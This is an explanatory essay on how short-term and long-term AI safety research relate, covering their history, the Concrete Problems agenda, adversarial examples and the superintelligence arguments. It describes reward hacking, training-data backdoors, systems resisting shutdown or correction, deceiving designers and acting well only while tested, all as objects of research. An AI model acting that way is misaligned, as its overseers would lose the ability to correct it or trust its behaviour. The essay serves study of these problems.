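# Short-term and long-term research in AI safety, and the aim they are said to share

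## What the two research agendas are and how they came to be separated

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Since about 2015, researchers in the field have commonly sorted their work into two kinds. Short-term research (often called "near-term") deals with AI systems that exist or soon will, and mostly tries to make existing techniques more reliable. Long-term research looks for ways to get systems much more capable than today's to preserve human values. These systems range up to superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds people in practically every cognitive task. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the two kinds of research compete or belong to a single effort.

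Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad definition of AI safety, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree if asked. But they argue that these researchers often speak as though the field covered only catastrophes from future systems, and treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

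### One example of each

Suppose a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane was trained mostly on video of dry roads in good light. If wet snow half covers the markings, and nothing in the training data looked like this, the software may keep steering towards the verge with a high confidence score. Engineers call such a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use a distributional shift. They call a system robust if it keeps behaving as intended under unusual, changed or hostile inputs. Making the lane-keeping system robust, or at least getting it to hand over to the driver in time, is short-term research because the system already exists, and engineers can test it in snow and withdraw it if it fails.

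*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) begins its long-term example with a robot vacuum cleaner, a case borrowed from a textbook. The owner tells the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its own dirt container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The fault lies in the specification, the formal statement of what a system is to do, which should have mentioned the cleanliness of the floor instead of the quantity of dirt. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

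A wrongly stated goal does little harm in a vacuum cleaner, because the owner can switch it off and the manufacturer can rewrite the goal. Long-term research is about what happens when a system with such a goal is more capable than the people who would have to correct it. Being shut down or given a different goal would stop the system from finishing almost any task, so a system that plans well enough has a reason to prevent both. A system is corrigible if it instead lets people correct it, repurpose it or shut it down. The wider problem of giving an AI system goals compatible with human values is called value alignment.

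Russell and his co-authors describe a proof that an AI system is safe as showing that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The car fails because snow makes φ false, whereas the vacuum cleaner satisfies ψ, but ψ is wrong. Both kinds of fault can occur in a household appliance or a superintelligence, so they can't be used to separate short-term from long-term research. The distinction depends on how capable the system is, and therefore on whether people can still intervene once the fault appears.

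### From early speculation to the panel of 2008–09

Worry about superintelligence is much older than the labels "short-term" and "long-term". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could design a better successor, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". The writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea in a 1993 essay and added that the human race might not survive it. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge, along with the more optimistic futurist Ray Kurzweil, at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

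Organised work began outside university computer science. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. It first aimed to build a safe advanced AI and later studied the dangers of one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and advanced AI was among its subjects.

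The AI profession's own response came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel in 2008 on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became prominent sceptics about the danger of superintelligence. The participants met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

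The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes three subgroups. One examined the pace of AI and the popular fear of losing control of it. A second worked on shorter-term challenges: privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, smooth handovers between automation and a human operator, and the prospect of criminals or hostile governments building cleverer malware. A third considered legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw.

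The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on pace and control proposed telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and refocusing attention on "actionable, shorter-term challenges". This was an early statement of the view that present systems should come first. But the panelists also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

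The scepticism dates from a slow period in AI research, which limits how much can be read into it. Horvitz and Selman remark that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. About five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling that the field needed careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action", and that warnings from outside had seemed overblown. By then, he thought, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

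### The book and the letter

Deep neural networks, which learn from very large numbers of examples, began to do well at image recognition in 2012. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, people in the field were newly receptive to its concerns. In its best-known example, engineers tell a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as it can. The system starts turning the Earth into a paperclip factory and blocks anyone who interferes, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Burden et al. credit the book with bringing such concerns to a wide audience, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it.

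In January 2015, researchers from both camps signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the AI research community from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark. In the short letter, the signatories recommended more research on keeping AI dependable and useful to society as it grows more powerful. They stated their aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and added that researchers could start on concrete problems at once. They did not ask for a pause or a law, and the word "superintelligence" does not appear in the letter's text.

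More than 8,000 people signed the letter. They included the founders of DeepMind, three of the leading figures in deep learning (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun), and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk drew the most publicity, but the signatures of people who disagreed with one another matter more for the history of the division. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Rees signed, and so did Etzioni, who later argued in print against the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity. Eight of the 25 members of the AAAI panel, including both chairs, appear among the prominent signatories. The letter leaves open how near superintelligence was and how much it mattered, as it had to for all of these people to accept it.

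The labels come from the research document attached to it, by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark. Its two main headings are short-term research priorities and long-term research priorities. The three drafted it with input from people who had attended a conference on the future of AI that same month. The document went through several versions, so it is dated 2015 in some places and 2016 in others. Some readers called the agenda "anti-AI", a description Russell and colleagues rejected with some heat.

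The short-term list is broader than the phrase "making systems reliable" would suggest. It has three parts:

- economics, including forecasts of which jobs AI will automate, and policies for people who lose work
- law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy
- computer science for robust AI, under the four headings of verification, validity, security and control

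Of the short-term topics, only computer science has a counterpart in the long-term list, which repeats the same four headings for much more capable systems. The AAAI panel had kept legal and ethical questions separate from both time horizons, and Horvitz still described it that way in 2014, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. A few months later, the research document divided the work into only short-term and long-term research, and put law and ethics under "short-term". After that, a reader could reasonably take short-term research to mean testing a lane-keeping system in snow, drafting a privacy statute, or both.

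### Two divisions with one vocabulary

That matters because people use the words "short-term" and "long-term" for two different divisions.

One division is within AI safety. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) describes a "significant tension" in the safety community between researchers concerned with near-term safety and those who work on superintelligence. *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) calls the opposing factions presentists and futurists. An engineer who makes image classifiers robust and a theorist who studies corrigibility differ over which systems to think about, but both regard the problem as getting a machine to do what people intend.

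The other division is between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates both fields in their present form to the mid-2010s and traces them to different origins. Safety grew out of the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky and concentrated on alignment, often in mathematical terms. Ethics came from older research on how algorithms affect society, and it grew as deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm.

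The two fields also explain failure differently. Suppose a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to see an old inequity in the social system reproduced in software, and ask whose interests the objective served.

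Relations between the AI ethics and AI safety communities can be poor. In a 2022 talk, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety, said he had until recently thought the terms "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), who recounts the talk in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks this is an exaggeration, though a smaller one than he would like.

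*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both of which date from 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own, so the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. A language model graded each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. It placed 95.4% of the papers in the category of disengagement, and only 32 papers were open attacks. *Bridging the Gap* describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, which seems too strong for what was measured, since a paper on a narrow technical point would presumably land in the same category just because it had no reason to mention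 the other field.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Just 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two groups. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers were classed as "mixed" because their work included keywords from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate groups. The gap is probably real, but its size depends on how one defines the categories.

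Roytburg and Miller put robustness and distributional shift on the safety side, together with existential risk. So the lane-keeping engineer and the superintelligence theorist, who are on opposite sides of the division within safety, both count as safety researchers when the field is divided into safety and ethics.

Many authors nevertheless describe the gap between AI safety and AI ethics as one between long-term and short-term issues. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) gives privacy and algorithmic bias as examples of short-term issues. Häggström reports that this usage is common but wants to drop it, since many experts now expect the supposedly long-term events soon. He characterises AI safety by its focus on existential risk, which leaves the engineer working on lane-keeping in neither field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for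 Everyone*, object to equating AI safety with existential risk. Their review of mostly peer-reviewed literature found a vast array of safety work on current systems, and they worry that a field known only for extinction scenarios will put off potential contributors.

The confusion makes some complaints ambiguous. Someone who says that long-term research crowds out short-term research may mean that robustness engineers lose funding or that researchers on bias do, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. It is clearer to use "short-term research" for work on the safety of present systems and "AI ethics" for the study of fairness, accountability and present social harms.

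### The positions

Five views of how the agendas relate recur in the literature.

- Some researchers would put present systems first, because people already depend on them and engineers can test whether a remedy works.
- Others would put superintelligence first, on the ground that a mistake there could be impossible to undo and the research may take a long time.
- Defenders of the shared-aim argument hold that both kinds of research seek safe interaction between people and AI, and Sarma and colleagues accordingly see an "organic continuum" on which anyone may work at either end.
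- Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think that the categories themselves are at fault, because they run together how advanced a system is, how distant its effects are, how certain those effects are and how extreme.
- A last group, with most of its members in AI ethics, regards talk of superintelligence as a harmful distraction that takes money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now.

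## The case for making present AI techniques safer first

The main argument researchers give for working on present systems first is that engineers can learn from them by experiment. An engineer can watch an existing system fail, change something and check whether the failure goes away. Nobody can do that with a machine whose design is unknown, so a mistaken theory about superintelligence could survive for decades without an experiment to contradict it. These researchers also point out that people already depend on systems that fail, and that some of those people get hurt.

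Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned this position into a technical programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They thought public discussion of AI accidents had focused too much on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly written goal, and that these scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They preferred to discuss faults like one that some of them had met in their own work, in which a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. Other laboratories can reproduce that fault and check any claim to have fixed it.

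### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known statement of this position comes from Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel and by 2015 worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview, he compared efforts to stop a future AI from becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", and said he worked on neither. He said Mars might be crowded and polluted hundreds of years from now, and people might be dying there, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. The interview is archived as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Robohub's link to the original, under the same title, credits the news site Fusion and is dated 27 February 2015.

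Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. English-to-Chinese translation software had by then processed nearly all the parallel texts in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and it still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. He repeated the comparison in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, writing, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports that he made it again and added that the hype about evil AI covered up a more serious issue, the loss of jobs.

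In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replied that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work. He also thought the Mars analogy was false, because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggested that a better analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

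Russell's reply works well against the claim that the danger is too distant, but less well against Ng's other claim, that he would not know where to begin. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit and calculate how hard to push it, but in 2015 nobody could describe the machine that was supposed to be dangerous. Still, Ng's standard would rule out work on any fault until it had appeared, and some precautions have to come earlier, such as the fire escapes that architects include in their drawings. Ng's translation example also predates large language models, so it is less persuasive now than it was then.

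### Five problems and an imaginary cleaning robot

Amodei and his co-authors define an accident as a case where designers had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system they built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sort accidents by what went wrong. The designers may have written down the wrong objective, or they may have the right one but checking it often would take too many resources. The system may also do harm when the objective is correct, either while it is learning or because it learned from poor data. Most of their examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. They illustrate the five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

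The first problem is negative side effects. If a robot's reward depends only on getting a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything the robot might break. A general penalty for changing the room would avoid the need for a list, but it is hard to define. If it measures how far the room has moved from its original state, the robot also has a reason to stop people from moving things. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids that, but "doing nothing" is a poor baseline when the robot is holding something heavy.

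Another proposal penalises the robot for its influence, using a measure from information theory of how precisely its actions can control its surroundings. This measure can understate large effects. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for a single bit, because the robot either presses it or doesn't. Amodei and colleagues point out these failures themselves and call the proposals preliminary.

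The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again is an example of reward hacking, the second problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." In the paper's own example, a designer notices that an office robot uses more bleach the more it cleans, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. The measurement stops being useful once it becomes a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Capping the total reward would prevent some extreme strategies, but it would not stop a robot rewarded for seeing no mess from closing its eyes. The paper also suggests trip wires, which are loopholes that designers leave open on purpose and monitor so that they can stop the system if it exploits one.

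Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when good supervision takes too much time or effort to provide often. The best test of a cleaning robot's work might be how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but no user will do that thousands of times. The robot has to learn mostly from signals that are easy to measure, such as visible dirt, and it can satisfy those by hiding dirt under the rug. One remedy is to give the full evaluation on a small share of attempts and have the system learn which of the easy signals predict it. A simple experiment would test whether a system that sees the reward on a random 10% of attempts learns nearly as fast as one that sees it on all of them.

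### Safe exploration and distributional shift

The last two problems arise during learning or from its limits, and both already had a sizeable literature in 2016.

A system that learns by trial and error has to try some actions whose results it cannot predict. In a video game, the worst outcome is a lower score. A cleaning robot might usefully experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Common exploration methods choose some actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and neither approach avoids danger. Engineers often program safeguards by hand, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, overriding the learned controller. That works if there are only a few dangers and the engineers know all of them, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

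Research on safe exploration looks for more general methods. The system can practise in a simulator, though a simulator will always leave something out. It can experiment freely where it could recover from even the worst action, as a quadcopter can when it is high above the ground. Or it can take only actions from which a trusted backup controller could recover. A person could also approve risky actions, but the system may need to try too many, too quickly, for anyone to keep up.

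The lane-keeping system's problem with snow is an example of distributional shift, in which the data a system encounters in use differ from the data it was trained on. The engineers want the system to perform well on the new data. Where it can't, they want it to detect that it is performing badly and act cautiously or ask for help.

One standard method gives each training example x the weight p\*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose snow appears in 1% of the training images but in half of the images from a winter road. Each snowy training image then gets a weight of 50, and each dry one a weight of about 0.5. The engineers can use the weighted data to estimate how well the system will do in winter, or to retrain it. But the result then depends largely on a few images, so the estimate is unreliable, and if the training set contains no snow, there are no snowy images to weight. The method also requires that the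 right answer for a given image be the same in both settings. Without labelled data from the winter road, the engineers can't check whether this is true, and if it is false, the system may fail with no warning.

Researchers can also train a system on several different distributions, hoping that if it copes with all of them, it will cope with a new one. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports that one of its authors found this helped with speech recognition. The paper also proposes a test in which researchers would train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset, play it noisy and accented speech, and check whether its confidence falls when its accuracy does.

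"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out to propose an experiment for each of its five problems, though the cleaning robot it used as an example was hypothetical. The paper conceded that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the time, or that designers could correct it without much harm. It focused on these problems partly because they were expected to get worse as systems became more autonomous. Its objection to the "futurist community", its name for groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, seems to have been less to their subject than to their distance from modern machine learning. According to the paper, its own approach should be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

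Real failures are also more complicated than those in the robot example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real-world cases and looks for aspects of each that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

### The worst small change

An adversary searches for inputs on which the software fails, whereas snow falls on the road regardless of what the software does. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong.

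*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the defence as an optimisation problem with one optimisation inside another. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L (a measure of error) small. Adversarially robust training looks for the parameters that solve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an input, y is its correct label and δ is a change to the input no larger than ε. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each input. The outer part chooses parameters for which even that change does little damage on average. Everything depends on which changes count as permitted. A model that withstands small changes in brightness may still fail when somebody rotates the picture.

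A simple classifier shows why the worst change is so much worse than a typical one. It multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one example scores +0.8, so the answer is "yes". An adversary who can change each value by 0.1 lowers the values that have positive weights and raises the others, so each change takes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 off the score. Together the changes take off 1.0, so the score drops to −0.2 and the answer becomes "no".

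If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel out. The score typically moves by √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03, and the answer stays the same. An engineer who tested this classifier with random noise would conclude it was extremely reliable.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that tiny changes to an input can fool neural networks because the networks behave in nearly linear ways. Neural networks are not linear, but their designers make them behave this way because it makes them easier to train. The researchers tested their explanation on images of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range between blank paper and ink, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. A network that misread under 2% of ordinary digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an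 average confidence of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network of the same kind on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, generating new alterations against the current version of the network as it learned. Its error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%. Control networks trained with random noise of the same size still misread 86.2% and 90.4% of the altered digits, so noise gave almost no protection, as in the linear example. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. But the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, and the 17.9% error rate applies only to alterations made with one quick method.

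Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the number of inputs. In the linear example, the adversary's advantage over random noise is the square root of that number, so it grows with the size of the image. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist because the boundary between the classes lies close to the data, however many inputs there are. The linear example is also compatible with this view, because if the score had been +5 instead of +0.8, the same thousand changes would have lowered it only to +4.

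### The 2021 regrouping

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a new list of research problems after large language models such as GPT-3 had appeared. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 list. The new list has four headings and, like the earlier one, favors problems that researchers can start on immediately.

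Research on robustness covers adversaries and rare events. Even something as ordinary as a stop sign can involve many rare events. It may be tilted, half hidden or printed on a shirt, or a traffic officer may be holding it upside down, in which case a driver should ignore it. The agenda also includes research on attacks other than small changes to pixels. Someone trying to get malware past a detector doesn't need to make it look almost identical to a harmless program.

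Monitoring means detecting problems with a model. One part of it is calibration. When a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time, which gives the people in charge some idea when to overrule the model. Another part is the search for hidden behaviour. An attacker who tampers with the training data of a face-recognition lock could teach it to open for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery, and ordinary tests would not reveal this. Models can also have abilities that nobody planned, as when GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic at larger sizes without explicit training in it.

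The third heading, alignment, included side effects and reward hacking. By then there was a real example in addition to the cleaning robot. In a boat-racing game, a system earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The fourth heading covers the setting in which people use a model, including the security of the computers it runs on and the quality of institutions' decisions about it. Hendrycks and colleagues called this "External Safety" in the December 2021 version and "Systemic Safety" in a later one.

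The 2021 agenda fits the present-systems-first position less closely than the 2016 one. It emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks", and its case for starting early is closer to Russell's view than to Ng's. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense finding that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. They add that it takes time to establish whether a solution works. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review years before anyone found the flaw.

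### The agenda in 2025–26

Researchers have since taken up much of what was on both lists. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, found in a search that ended in November 2023, and sorted them by the risk each one addresses. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, and the next largest with a lack of monitoring. Safe exploration and adversarial attacks each had a group. The number of papers had been growing since 2016. However, most of the work on safe reinforcement learning took place in simulation, so methods were often tested on simulated robots rather than real ones.

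Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem even for image classifiers. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) revisited whether the number of inputs causes the problem. They shrank high-resolution images in steps, so that the content stayed the same while the number of pixels varied widely. They then measured how large a change an attacker needs to succeed at a fixed rate against a range of neural networks. The change needed got smaller as the resolution went up, both for standard networks and for those with added protection. Forcing a network to give one particular wrong answer required only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong answer, and that gap also narrowed at higher resolutions.

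Mathematicians had seemed to have an explanation for this. A theorem by Shafahi and others concerns images with n pixel values between 0 and 1. It gives a lower bound on the probability that a classifier either gets an image wrong or would get it wrong after a change of mean squared size γ:

1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

U is the highest density that the class reaches in the space of possible images. If the class is spread evenly over the space, U is 1. For changes of about 3% of the range per pixel (γ = 0.001), the bound is then 63% with 100 pixels and over 99% with 1,000, so at high resolution almost every image would be vulnerable regardless of the classifier.

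But real images are not spread evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that each class occupies a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as the resolution rises. U then grows exponentially, and the bound can fall below zero, where it no longer constrains anything. The theorem therefore does not show that robust classifiers for real images are impossible. High-resolution images are easier to attack, but the best-known explanation rests on an assumption that real images violate. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and the data or in the networks themselves.

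The history of defences is the best evidence on whether experiments correct this field's mistakes. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes how researchers tailored attacks to particular defences and got past more than 50 published at leading machine-learning venues. This supports the argument for working on present systems, because experiments exposed false claims, and no one can promise the same for a theory about superintelligence. But it also means that dozens of defences passed peer review without working. Researchers responded with public leaderboards that test every model in the same framework. However, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a weak attack can make a fragile model look robust, and describes AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks by how well they expose a model's real weaknesses.

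Most of the field has since moved from image classifiers to language models, where the argument from testability is weaker. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that progress was slow even on toy problems such as small changes to images, and that the new problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. Anyone can check whether a change to an image was small enough and whether it flipped the classifier's label, but no rule that simple determines whether a chatbot's answer is harmful or which prompts an attacker may use.

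Cost is a further obstacle. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that outsiders will not expose bad defences for language models as they did for image classifiers, because the models are expensive to run and the known attacks on them are inefficient. Many researchers will have neither the resources nor the incentive to check someone else's defence. It proposes returning to simpler problems with measurable, reproducible objectives, which is close to the recommendation in the 2016 list.

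## The case for working on superintelligence and human values first

The case for putting superintelligence first begins with the possibility that a failure would leave nobody able to try again, whereas researchers whose defence against adversarial examples failed could publish another the next year. Its supporters also argue that the harm could include human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, that the research may take longer than the warning people get, and that few people are working on the problem.

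### Stakes, time and second chances

In 2023 the chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with hundreds of AI scientists and public intellectuals, signed a one-sentence statement. They asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes it in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* as a sign that opinion had shifted. The signatures show that the people building the systems had come to share the worry, but judging how large the risk is requires an account of how the harm would come about.

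In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that most goals would give a superintelligent system incentives to take what people need and to deceive anyone who might change its design. A system can meet nearly any goal better with more resources, people are already using many of the resources within reach, and the machine would not acquire compassion or a sense of fairness by default. The argument doesn't assume the machine is malicious, and they see no reason to expect a lust for power in a machine that doesn't share our evolutionary history.

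Soares and Fallenstein also think that designers need some theory to build a safe system, though not to build an unsafe one. Their example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that works through a tree of every move and reply. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who know about it can say what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same sort of foundation for general intelligence, with no guarantee that it would take less than the 114 years between Poe and Shannon. They concede that in many fields the application came before the theory, but they claim that this is the wrong order when mistakes can kill people.

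Those who would start with present systems rely heavily on testing. Soares and Fallenstein respond by citing a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. The oscillator was harmless, and the experimenters could inspect it at leisure. But a system that can recognise a test may have a reason to behave well until the test is over, so a clean result could mean less as systems become more capable.

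MIRI chose its topics partly because it thought few people were working on them. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out because it already had a lively research community. They also left out work that people could safely hand over to AI systems later. They thought a capable automated engineer could improve computer vision, but that nobody should ask a machine with an incentive to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove that incentive. AI safety has grown a great deal since 2014, so it is now more plausible that particular topics are neglected than that the whole field is.

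### The insurance argument

Russell and colleagues asked readers to accept much less in the 2015 research document. They argued that long-term research deserves a modest investment if there is a "non-negligible" probability that AI researchers will build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, even if they don't think a fire is likely.

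They thought few researchers would confidently call the probability negligible, given how badly such predictions had turned out. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". These examples are a biased sample, since people seldom retell stories in which the sceptic was right.

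A critic can object that the same reasoning justifies work on any remote danger. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths, so even an alien invasion would deserve research funding. Homeowners buying fire insurance are in a better position because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, set premiums accordingly, and pay out after a fire. Nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence, and research provides no compensation if it turns out not to help.

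The analogy also skips a step, because the argument uses the probability that AI researchers succeed, while the fire corresponds to a catastrophe that their success might cause. To estimate the benefit of research done now, one has to multiply the chance that such systems arrive by the chance that they would then cause a catastrophe, and by the share of that risk the research would remove. With made-up figures of 10%, 10% and 1%, the research removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, which is a lot if the catastrophe is extinction. The last figure is especially hard to estimate.

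Superintelligence is still a better candidate for insurance than an alien invasion, because companies are spending heavily to build it and there is a plausible account of how it could do harm. But the argument supports only a modest investment, and doesn't show that this research should come before work on present systems. To reach that conclusion, supporters usually need the probability of disaster to be high, and MIRI's leaders think it is. MIRI (2025) describes the default outcome of developing superintelligence as "lethal".

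### Why human values are hard to write down

MIRI's founders originally wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Bourgon recounts that Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, explains that it is a mistake to infer what a system's goal is from its skill at pursuing it. He illustrates the problem with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full. Suppose the broom runs a program that looks for the actions most likely to result in a full cauldron. The program ignores everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. It also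 never finishes, because even when it calculates a 99.9% probability that the cauldron is full, another bucket might raise that probability slightly, in case there is a leak.

Soares quotes Russell on a more general version of the first fault. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Software that minimises an office's heating bill, with no instruction about temperature, will turn the heating off in January. The designer can't list everything that matters, just as they can't list everything a robot might break on its way across a room.

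Russell and colleagues did not think the law could provide a ready-made list of values. They thought that even a literal translation of a whole body of law into a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) was far beyond current capabilities and would be highly unsatisfactory anyway. Legislators write for people who already share most of their values and can apply a rule flexibly in unforeseen cases, whereas a machine may lack that background.

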